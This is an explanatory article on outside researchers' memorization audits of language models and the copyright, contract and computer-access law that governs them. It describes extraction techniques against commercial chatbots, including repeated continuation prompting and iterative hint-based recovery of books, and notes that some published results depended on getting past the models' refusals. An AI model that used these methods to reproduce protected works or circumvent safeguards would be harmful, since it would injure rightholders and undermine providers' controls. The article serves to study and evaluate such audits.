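# Training-data extraction and memorization audits by outside researchers: what copyright exceptions, contracts and access laws allow

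## What a memorization audit involves and which laws it touches

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its makers train it on very large collections of writing, and some of that writing stays in the finished model in a form that users can extract nearly word for word. A memorization audit is an attempt to extract this text in order to learn what went into the training. The auditor is an outside researcher who works without special permission or help from the provider, the company that trains the model or offers it to users. The rightholder is whoever owns the copyright, or a related right, in a work that the provider may have used, such as a novelist or a publishing house.

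A memorization audit touches copyright law because the auditor has to copy text that belongs to someone else. It also touches contract law, because the auditor reaches the model through an account that comes with conditions, and computer-access law, because the model runs on computers the provider controls.

### Why outsiders look for training text

Providers tell the public little about their training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The companies earned an average of 15% of the available points for disclosing the properties of their data (its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can see or rebuild it), and eight of the 13 earned none. They averaged 31% for disclosing how they had acquired the data. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to copyright lawsuits, which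 give the companies being sued good reason to keep quiet about their sources. But IBM scored 100% in both categories, so lawsuits can't be the whole explanation.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, trace that duty to a stated aim of helping rightholders and others enforce their rights. In January 2026 they could find five such summaries. Enforcement began in August, and the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The lab also grades the summaries for usefulness against its own checklist. It gives a D+ to OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra and to Anthropic's for Claude Fable 5.1, and an A+ to the small French developer Pleias. But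 providers need only write something "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so a novelist can't look up a title in it.

California has required a summary of training data since January 2026, with much the same result. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data and material from users and human labellers. Copyright holders cannot tell from the disclosure whether their own works are included.

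A recovered passage is more direct evidence. Suppose a chatbot without web search is given the first line of a page from a little-quoted novel and correctly continues for several hundred words. Luck and good guessing can't explain that, so the text of the page must have been in the training data in some form, though perhaps in a copy other than the published book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) calls a sufficiently long match "overwhelming evidence" of memorization. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the text was absent, because models memorize only part of their training data and a given test can recover only part of what they have memorized (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*). An audit can therefore contradict a provider's training-data claim, meaning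 a statement about what it did or did not train a model on, but it is far less useful for confirming a claim that a book was left out.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and membership inference

Lawyers and engineers often use the first three of these words interchangeably. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) defines each one separately for legal readers.

Memorization is a state of the model. A model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct from it, by whatever means, an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that particular text. This state comes about in training, and it persists whether or not anyone ever types a prompt. Regurgitation is an event: the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user had in mind. Extraction is regurgitation that the user intended. A student who asks for help with a short story and receives a page of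 somebody's published novel has come across regurgitation, and an auditor who gets the same page by trying for it has extracted it. (EU database law also speaks of "extraction", but there it means taking contents out of a database.)

A loose resemblance is not enough for any of the three. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of a generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but no such picture existed for the model to memorize. The nearest equivalent for a novel might be an accurate plot summary. A model could have derived the plot from reviews, so the summary does little to show that the provider trained on the novel itself.

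Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as querying a trained model to predict whether a particular example was in its training data. In a typical version, the tester measures how predictable a passage is for the model and treats unusually high predictability as a sign that the model was trained on it. The result is a statistical estimate rather than recovered text, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it can't serve as proof. A convincing test needs a known false-positive rate, which is how often the test gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the text. Outsiders can't measure that rate because they don't know the full training set and can't afford to retrain a large model without the text.

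Zhang and colleagues do accept extraction as a sound basis for proof. This is legally awkward for the auditor because extraction, unlike membership inference, succeeds only when the model outputs a copy of the protected passage.

### An audit of 100 novels

A university team owns printed copies of 100 novels, all still in copyright. It scans them and converts the scans to searchable text. These files are its reference texts, the copies it will compare with the model's output. The team then opens an account with the provider of a commercial chatbot and connects through the paid programming interface, which lets its software send prompts and collect answers in bulk. It selects 200 passages from each novel, sends the beginning of each one, and asks the model to continue, for a total of 20,000 prompts. The team stores the answers, compares them with the reference texts, and publishes the match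 rate for each novel, with three short excerpts to show readers what a match looks like.

This team is invented, but Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a similar audit in *Extracting books from production language models*. In August and September 2025 they tested four commercial models on eleven in-copyright books and other works, and compared the output with the originals. In most experiments they recovered a tenth of the book or less, but they recovered almost all of two in-copyright books from one model. They notified the four providers and waited 90 days before publishing. They released full side-by-side comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain.

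What the university team thinks of as one experiment is, for a lawyer, at least seven acts.

| Act | What the team does | Law that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the terms | Opens the account and agrees to the provider's terms of service | Contract |
| Making reference texts | Scans the novels and converts them to searchable text | Copyright |
| Querying | Sends 20,000 prompts, each with a few lines of a novel | Contract; copyright; access law, if the team works around a refusal or a block |
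| Causing an output | Prompts the model to generate the lines that follow | Copyright; contract |
| Storing the output | Keeps the answers and compares them with the scans | Copyright; contract, if the terms restrict the use of answers |
| Sharing with reviewers | Lets other researchers check the answers against the scans | Copyright; contract, on the same condition |
| Publishing excerpts | Prints three short extracts beside the match rates | Copyright; contract, on the same condition |

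The audit is split up this way because a legal rule may permit one act but not cover the next. For example, permission to scan a book for analysis does not necessarily include permission to print parts of it in an article.

Querying also involves a lot of copying. Models handle text in fragments called tokens, and researchers commonly prompt with 50 of them, or roughly 37 words. At that length, the team's prompts alone would send the provider about 7,400 words from each novel. If the model correctly continued every prompt at the same length, it would return another 7,400.

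### What copyright controls

Copyright gives the rightholder exclusive rights over a work, and the two that matter most for an audit are reproduction and making available to the public. Reproduction means copying all or part of a work, including as a digital file. Making available means putting a work where members of the public can reach it when and where they choose, such as on a website. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses both rights in connection with a chatbot's answers. It is a legal opinion for the EU's Court of Justice in a dispute over a news publisher's articles and Google's Gemini chatbot.

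Scanning a novel is clearly reproduction. Posting excerpts online involves both rights. Sharing files with two or three reviewers is harder to classify, because so small a group may not count as a public. Match rates are the easiest part of the audit to publish, because copyright protects an author's expression and a calculated percentage reproduces none of the novel's text.

An exception is a rule that lets someone do one of these acts without the rightholder's permission. Many exceptions are narrow. They may cover only certain people, purposes and kinds of use, and someone must meet every condition to benefit. Several countries have an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text or data to generate information. This exception is the obvious candidate for an audit that compares 20,000 answers with 100 books. The United States relies largely on fair use, a flexible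 standard that judges apply case by case.

International treaties limit the copyright exceptions that lawmakers can write. Under the three-step test, an exception must cover a special case, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. Courts in some legal systems also consult the test when deciding how far an existing exception reaches. Szpunar applies each condition in turn to the EU's text and data mining exception.

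For the 100 novels, the first condition is that the exception must have a definite scope. Research on what AI companies trained their models on is much more definite than "useful purposes". The second condition concerns normal exploitation, which means earning money from a novel through sales and licences. The issue is whether the team's copies could replace ones that people would otherwise pay for. Cooper warns against inferring this from a match rate, because a model can memorize a book without producing output close and complete enough to replace it on the market. Three short excerpts in a journal article are unlikely to lose a novelist any readers, but a public folder of all the scans might lose many. The third condition allows some harm to the rightholder if it is reasonable, so precautions such as locking the files away count in the team's favour.

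### Why permission under copyright isn't enough

A copyright exception prevents the rightholder from objecting to a particular copy, but it does not by itself release the team from its contract with the provider. If the terms of service forbid attempts to recover training data, the team breaches the contract by trying, even if every copy it makes is lawful under copyright. Some statutes make a contract term unenforceable where it forbids what an exception allows. This rule, known as contract override, applies only to the exceptions for which the legislator has provided it.

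Computer-access law is a separate body of law that protects whoever is in charge of a computer system against people who enter or use it without authority. It can apply even where nobody has copied a protected work. Related rules forbid circumventing technical protection measures, which are barriers to access or copying, and an exception that permits the copy doesn't automatically permit breaking the barrier. These rules become relevant once the chatbot refuses to continue a passage, as two of the four models did when Ahmed and colleagues first asked, and the auditor has to decide whether to stop or look for a way around the refusal.

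These bodies of law apply independently. *Frankenstein* is out of copyright, so a team that audits a model with its text needs no copyright exception. The team is still bound by the provider's terms of service, and by access laws because the computers belong to someone else. Conversely, a provider might welcome the university team and waive every relevant clause of its terms, but this would not give the team the right to scan the novels.

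Copyright holders and AI developers may both object to an audit. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes copyright holders as fighting for better compensation and more say over the use of their work, and AI developers as fighting for more freedom to source and use data. A novelist whose book turns up in a model's answers may well welcome the audit, even though the team copied the book to carry it out. Cooper reports that prospective plaintiffs have been in touch about one extraction study, hoping to cite it in court. Other copyright holders will be less pleased, particularly any who would rather sell researchers a licence than see them rely on an exception.

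The provider generally has more to lose from the result. It has no copyright in the novels, so it will rely on its terms of service and access law, or close the account. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT had reproduced, OpenAI called the newspaper's prompting "misuse" and "not typical or allowed user activity". Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that a prompt can only bring out what training has already put into the model. Providers do have respectable reasons to discourage extraction. People could use the same technique to get free books or other people's private data, and to the provider, a research team's 20,000 prompts may look much like theirs. An auditor would therefore want to know in advance how a provider treats good-faith research. Wan and colleagues count a published policy on legal action against outside evaluators as a point of transparency.

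## How extraction yields evidence about training data

For each of its 20,000 prompts, the university team splits a 100-token passage from the book in half, sends the model the first 50 tokens, and compares the output with the other 50. The test succeeds if the two match exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard measure, both in research and in developers' reports on new models.

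Under an exact-match rule, a model that drops one comma fails, even though it has plainly reproduced the passage. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract the exact text. Some studies therefore allow a few differences and state how many.

The test suits a model that continues whatever text it receives. Chatbots have had further training to hold a conversation and don't usually continue a passage unprompted, so the auditor has to add an instruction to do so. The chatbot may then comply, make something up or decline.

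### How many tries an extraction takes

A language model doesn't normally give one fixed answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. The same prompt can produce the true text on one try and an invention on the next. To reproduce a 50-token passage, the model has to pick the right token 50 times in a row, so the probability of the whole passage is a product:

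p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Here q₁ is the probability of the correct first token given the prompt, q₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on. If the auditor sends the same prompt n times, the chance of seeing the passage at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every try fails. Researchers call this approach probabilistic extraction. It replaces the question of whether a model can produce a passage with the question of how often it does.

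Small differences in the probability of each token have large effects over a 50-token passage. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.98 produces the passage about once in three tries. At 0.90 per token, it does so about once in 200 tries. The last column of the table applies each case to the university team's 20,000 passages.

| Probability of each correct token | Probability of the passage (p) | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it | Prompts for 20,000 such passages |
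|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 | 140,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 580 | 11.6 million |
| 0.87 | 0.001 | 3,000 | 60 million |

The team has to write a program to send 140,000 prompts, so any contract terms on automated use and any limits the provider sets on traffic apply. Repeated prompting also increases the amount of copying, because each attempt sends the opening of the passage again.

The team needs fewer tries if it only wants to know whether a novel was in the training data, not how much of it the model memorized. Suppose each of the 200 passages from a novel has a p of 0.005 and the team tries each one once. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one match is about 63%.

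Auditors don't need to sample repeatedly from an open-weight model, which anyone can download. They can run it on their own computers and multiply the token probabilities to get the probability that it will generate a given passage. They can also search directly for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper et al., 2026) reports a search that recovers some low-probability passages with roughly as much computation as generating 20 samples. Commercial interfaces typically withhold the probabilities and don't allow such searches, so auditors of proprietary models have to send the most queries. They also face the most legal obstacles.

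### What three studies recovered from books

Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated by file-sharing. Several developers are known to have used Books3 for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated p for the second half of every window. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. For each book, they measured coverage, the share of its characters that lie inside at least one extracted passage.

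Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, with coverage of about 96% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta, was below 0.4%. Across random passages from Books3, the same model had memorized about 0.6%. Defendants in copyright cases have used low averages like this to call memorization a rare bug, but an average is a poor guide to how much of any one novel a model has memorized, so an audit has to report each book separately.

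Each window starts with genuine text from the book, so high coverage alone doesn't show that a model can recite the book from beginning to end. To test for this, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, and had it continue from its own output. It generated nearly the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

Ahmed and colleagues (2026) applied this second approach to commercial chatbots. They supplied a sentence or two from the start of a book, asked the model to continue, and went ahead only if the first answer roughly matched the true text. They then repeatedly asked for more without supplying further text. To score the result, they joined matching stretches separated only by trivial differences, and discarded any stretch of fewer than 100 matching words. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's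 Stone*.

| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest near-verbatim stretch | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 31 | $1.37 |

For a heavily memorized book, a few dozen requests may be enough to contradict a provider's denial, compared with the millions in the earlier calculation. An auditor needs to query in bulk to test many books or to find weaker memorization.

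These figures can't be used to rank the four models, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, adjusted the settings for each chatbot, and reported the run that recovered the most. Even the low scores represent a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 comes to about 3,200 words. An auditor who hasn't stored the output may also be unable to produce it again, because companies withdraw models. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025.

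In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the model more help. Their system provides a passage's chapter title, characters, first sentence and a summary of events, then prompts the model for the original wording. A second model compares the answer with the book and returns hints about what is missing or wrong, without quoting the text. This cycle runs up to five times. The researchers tested four models on 35 books and 20 scientific papers.

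They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, from 0 to 1. The average for copyrighted books was 0.46, compared with 0.26 for the best earlier method. They recovered about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens from the first *Harry Potter* book with Claude 3.7, while the best alternative found 75. Some results in this study and in that of Ahmed and colleagues depended on getting past commercial models' refusals.

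The summaries and hints come from the book, so a capable model might reconstruct a sentence from them without having memorized it. Duarte and colleagues tested this on five books published after the models were trained and found at most one matching passage per book and model. This suggests that such reconstruction is rare, but five books are a small sample. The researchers also counted 40-token passages with up to five mismatched tokens as matches, although the usual standard is 50 tokens.

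### What else could explain a match

Extraction is convincing evidence only if the auditor can rule out other explanations for the match, the simplest being that the text was easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 comparable ones from entries dated after the training cutoff. When asked for the next ten tokens, the model produced them correctly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore no better than guesswork. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

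Even thousands of short matches can mislead. Cooper criticises a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, for counting runs of only five words towards its headline claim that models could reproduce up to 90% of a book. For 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20% to 51% even though no matching run from the excerpt under test was longer than 20 words. Its prompts also contained detailed plot summaries, so a matching phrase could have come from the prompt. In the extreme case, a user could type in a sentence from the book and ask the model to repeat it, and the output would match perfectly without being evidence of memorization.

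Famous quotations are harder to deal with, because the model has memorized them but may have learned them from a source other than the book under test. Cooper and colleagues (2025) ran their procedure on Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. They still found four extractable areas in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These contained widely copied quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. An auditor should search the web for each matching passage and give little weight to any that appears on many sites.

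Whole pages of a novel may also circulate in pirated copies, reviews and fan forums, so a match rarely identifies the file that the provider used. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, most of which had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data or followed predictable patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted near matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

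The main test used continuations of only 25 tokens, half the usual minimum, and Cooper and colleagues (2026) object that a near-duplicate is training data for all practical purposes. But both papers support careful wording, because a long match is strong evidence against the claim "we did not train on this text in any form" and much weaker evidence against "we did not train on this particular copy".

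Live web retrieval is a separate problem, because many chatbots can search the web while composing an answer. If the chatbot finds the novel on a website and copies from it, even a word-for-word match is not evidence about the training data. The text reached the model through the prompt, much as if the user had pasted it in.

The auditor can reduce this risk by using the programming interface with search switched off and recording the settings. As a further check, Ahmed and colleagues tried a control text, *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published digitally in July 2025, after all four models' stated training cutoffs. None of the models could continue it. If one had, the most likely explanation would have been retrieval. This check for retrieval works only if the control text is as easy to find online as the novels under test, because a chatbot can't retrieve a book that isn't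 online. Even then, an outsider can't see everything that a provider's system adds to a prompt.

### Why a failed attempt doesn't show exclusion

Ahmed and colleagues also failed to extract a second novel, *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. The book dates from 2012 and is in Books3. The test cannot show whether the providers left it out of the training data or the models trained on it but memorized too little to detect.

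*Sandman Slim* is a stronger example because the novel is known to have been in the training data. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which contains the novel, yet the model reproduces almost none of it.

A particular test may also miss a passage that the model has memorized. Cooper and colleagues (2025) found coverage of about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B with prompts of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prompts of 800 tokens. The longer prompts have a legal drawback, since each contains around 600 words of the novel. In the study of commercial chatbots, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of a book, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more text when they restarted at each chapter.

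Some memorized text cannot be extracted with any realistic number of queries. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later novel by the same author that could not have been in Llama's training data. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had probabilities too high for general predictability to explain, but passages covering only 12.3% of it had a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 tries.

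A provider could also change the wording before training. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes a provider that rewrites protected texts without changing their meaning, trains on the new versions, and can later say that it never used the originals. An auditor who looks for the original wording may then find nothing, even though the provider used the protected texts.

### Membership inference and its false positives

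Membership inference can detect traces of training that are too weak to produce a copy, but it can also wrongly flag texts that were never used in training. A test with a 5% error rate of this kind would flag about five of 100 novels that a provider never used. Carlini and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers should judge such tests by how many training texts they find while wrongly flagging no more than 0.1% of other texts. Most earlier methods performed poorly by that standard.

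An outsider can't measure the rate directly, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to run the test on texts that appeared after training ended. Zhang and colleagues object that newer texts differ in other ways, such as the dates and events they mention, so the test may only be distinguishing old writing from new. Another is to use an author's unpublished drafts, which can't have been in the training data. The objection to this is that people quote and discuss a novel once it is published, so the published version may score as more familiar than the draft even if the model wasn't trained on the novel itself.

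Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. They imagine an auditor who presents a positive result to a judge, and a developer who responds by showing how often the same test wrongly flags similar texts. For a novel, these might be other books in the same series.

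*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines weak signals from across long documents and sets explicit limits on error. It also estimates how much extra error arises when the suspected texts and the comparison texts differ. This makes explicit the key assumption that the two sets are alike, but an outside auditor still has to show that the comparison is fair.

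Extraction also depends on comparison texts, but with long passages the gap between extracted text and comparison text is so wide that an imperfect comparison matters much less. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested Llama on *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model was trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of their threshold for extraction.

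### Marks planted before publication

A rightholder can avoid the comparison problem by planting a random mark in a text before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later compares the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to the other numbers that could have been drawn. If the model never trained on the article, the chance that the real number ranks among the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers, the chance of ranking in the top thousand is at most one in a million. The publisher can calculate this without knowing the rest of the training data.

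*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark documents with invisible characters, which suit texts such as novels, where visible numbers would look odd. Each mark consists of a cue and a reply, placed in different parts of the document. The auditor later prompts the model with text containing the cue and checks whether the model outputs the reply. The method detected 96.7% of the marked collections with no false positives, even when only 40 documents, or 4% of the total, carried a mark.

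These results come from fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training on specialised texts, not from initial training, where a novel would usually be one item among millions. Li and colleagues also assume that the provider isn't trying to remove the marks, but a provider that knew about the invisible characters could strip them out. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) instead rewrites the text so that its wording carries a hidden signal, again to detect fine-tuning. This may be acceptable for a database of product descriptions, but a novelist is unlikely to agree to it.

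*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) addresses rewording by the provider. Its hidden marks steer the model's responses on particular topics, and some of this effect survives paraphrasing of the entire document. The detection score stayed above 0.86, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

To use planted marks, the university team would need the rightholders as partners. A novelist who marks a manuscript for an audit will presumably permit the copying it requires, which would leave the provider's terms and access law as the main obstacles. But the mark has to be in the text before the provider collects it, so the method can't help with copies of the team's 100 novels that are already in circulation.

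## Where the copies are and who makes them

When the university team recovers a page of a novel, the text may exist in the model's weights (the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output), in the chatbot's answer, and in the files where the team saves that answer. A court would ask whether each of these is a reproduction and who made it. Whoever made the copy, whether the provider or the team, needs permission or an exception.

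The saved files are clearly copies made by the research team. German and English courts disagree about whether the model's weights count as copies. The German courts also discuss who is responsible for the model's answers, but say little about answers that a user has to work hard to get.

### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

The Munich Regional Court I decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA is a German collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes how GEMA tested ChatGPT with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of the pop song "Atemlos". The chatbot returned lyrics that were identical to the originals or slightly altered, and GEMA sued over nine of them.

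EU law gives rightholders control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The Regional Court of Munich I held that this covers memorized lyrics, because they are physically fixed in the model's weights and users can perceive them through the chat interface. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. It also found that the songs were too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced the lyrics by coincidence, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains.

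OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception. The court accepted that the exception covers the copying needed to assemble a training collection and convert it to machine-readable text, but held that it does not cover the copy that ends up in the model. Some commentators concluded that AI training falls outside the exception altogether. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment more narrowly, as permitting training that doesn't lead to memorization.

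The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its answers, to disclose how much it had used them and earned from them, and to pay damages. Each breach of the order could cost up to €250,000.

The judgment is less helpful to an auditor when the provider denies having trained on a text. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. The court therefore had to decide only whether the model had memorized them. An auditor facing that denial must also show that the text came from training, which means ruling out live web retrieval.

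### Stable Diffusion and the size of the weights

A week earlier, on 4 November 2025, the English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, it rejected the photo agency's argument that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was itself an infringing copy of the agency's pictures. The court accepted the experts' explanation that such models learn statistical patterns and do not store their training images. In a passage quoted by Taylor Wessing, it compared the size of the training collection, about 220 terabytes, with that of the model's weights, 3.44 gigabytes.

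The collection was thus about 64,000 times the size of the model, so the model can't contain all the images, though it could contain some of them. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book and almost none of *Sandman Slim*, so a general account of how a model learns isn't enough to determine whether it has memorized a particular work.

The outcomes differed partly because the evidence did. The English court reasoned from how diffusion models work, while the Munich court had outputs that matched particular songs. Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* notes that the Munich analysis depended mainly on users' interactions with the chatbot and on its outputs, and treats the ease of prompting as central to the ruling.

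### How the Munich court used extraction research

The same Munich court considered the question again on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*. Suno's model turns short text prompts into songs, and GEMA claimed that the model had memorized six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, GEMA prompted the model with the lyrics, the title and a musical style, but no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. It entered 338 prompts in all, repeating each identical prompt between four and 176 times.

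A match once in 176 tries is a rate of about 0.6%, close to the case of one passage in 200 tries in the earlier calculation. The court still found that the model contained the compositions, and it relied on computer-science research in several parts of its reasoning:

- **What memorization is.** The court followed the research in distinguishing ordinary learning of patterns from cases where the weights take over part of a work's content. It did not require an exact copy.
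- **Whether the model had room.** Suno said its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA was claiming only six works, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. Since Suno had trained on millions of recordings, even 1% would be tens of thousands of songs.
- **Whether to appoint an expert.** Suno had neither engaged with the studies nor offered another explanation for the matches, so the court refused to appoint one. A single matching output for each work was enough.

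Suno also argued that a copy in the legal sense must be stored in a stable, identifiable place and produce the same result each time. The court compared the model to a JPEG file, which can scatter the information for a picture, and to an MP3 file, which discards sounds that people can't hear. It held that the reproduction right doesn't depend on repeatable playback.

The court accepted a recognisable melody as a copy, which is a looser standard than researchers' usual extraction test for text, which requires 50 matching tokens in a row. A court might therefore still find a copy of a novel even if an auditor's exact-match test does not.

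Neither Munich judgment is final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reported in August 2026 that *GEMA v OpenAI* was pending before the Munich Court of Appeal. Suno could appeal to the same court. *Getty* is also a first-instance ruling, so all three decisions carry less authority than appellate rulings would.

### What the EU's top court may leave undecided

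In *GEMA v OpenAI* the Munich judges saw no need to ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance because they considered the law clear. They also noted that the Hungarian case *Like Company v Google* would give that court a chance to clarify it. The court might not do so, since on 3 November 2026 Szpunar advised it to decline the questions about training as hypothetical. One reason was that nothing showed that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The other was that training isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers.

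Szpunar addresses the hypothetical questions anyway, including the status of a trained model, but warns that some of his views are provisional. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the Court of Justice has begun deliberating but has not set a date for judgment. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice, the German appeal courts won't learn from this case whether a model can be a copy.

An audit can provide the kind of evidence that is missing. If someone had recovered long passages of the publisher's articles from Gemini with web search switched off, the publisher would have had a factual basis for its claim about training. It would still have faced the objection that training is not an online use.

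### Should ease of extraction decide the matter?

US courts have generally rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation, of everything in its training data. They have not yet ruled on the narrower question of whether a model contains copies of the works it has memorized. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale, predict how the courts will approach that question.

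A database stores a work in a form that a program can look up, whereas a model's weights hold statistical relationships that may be strong enough to generate the work but may also produce something else on the next try. Copyright statutes and earlier cases offer little guidance on an object that only might produce a copy. Lemley and Cooper therefore expect courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

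Under the test, Llama 3.1 70B would clearly contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of *Sandman Slim*. Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is a harder case, because the model's coverage of it rose steeply with longer prompts. It is also unclear how many tries are too many. A passage that appears once in three tries is surely easy to extract, but one that needs 3,000 probably isn't. The Munich court accepted a song that took up to 176 tries.

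Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy but consider it the most likely outcome under current law. Lemley has represented AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic, in copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.

Other critics accept that models can reproduce training text but deny that this ability makes the weights a copy. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, attributes one version of this view to Leistner and Antoine, who argue that the reproduction right doesn't apply because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Okoń describes this as a minority position. The same argument would also apply to a compressed file, since nobody can point to a sentence in its raw data, yet few people would deny that the file contains the text.

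*Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects, with more practical force, that if a model infringes whenever someone could reconstruct a work from it, an accidental by-product of training can defeat the purpose of the text and data mining exception. The Munich court accepted this consequence in *Suno*, holding that the exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology.

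Whether the weights are legally a copy affects the provider's liability more than what an audit can prove. A long match is evidence that the text was in the training data either way. An auditor can therefore report memorization as a technical finding without taking a position on infringement, and a provider can't refute the finding by citing *Getty*.

### Who makes the copy in the output

Providers have argued that users are responsible for a chatbot's answers because the answers appear only when users ask for them. According to the law firm CMS, Suno said that its outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts and so weren't attributable to the company. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues, 2026), a Google-funded study, also places responsibility for outputs on users.

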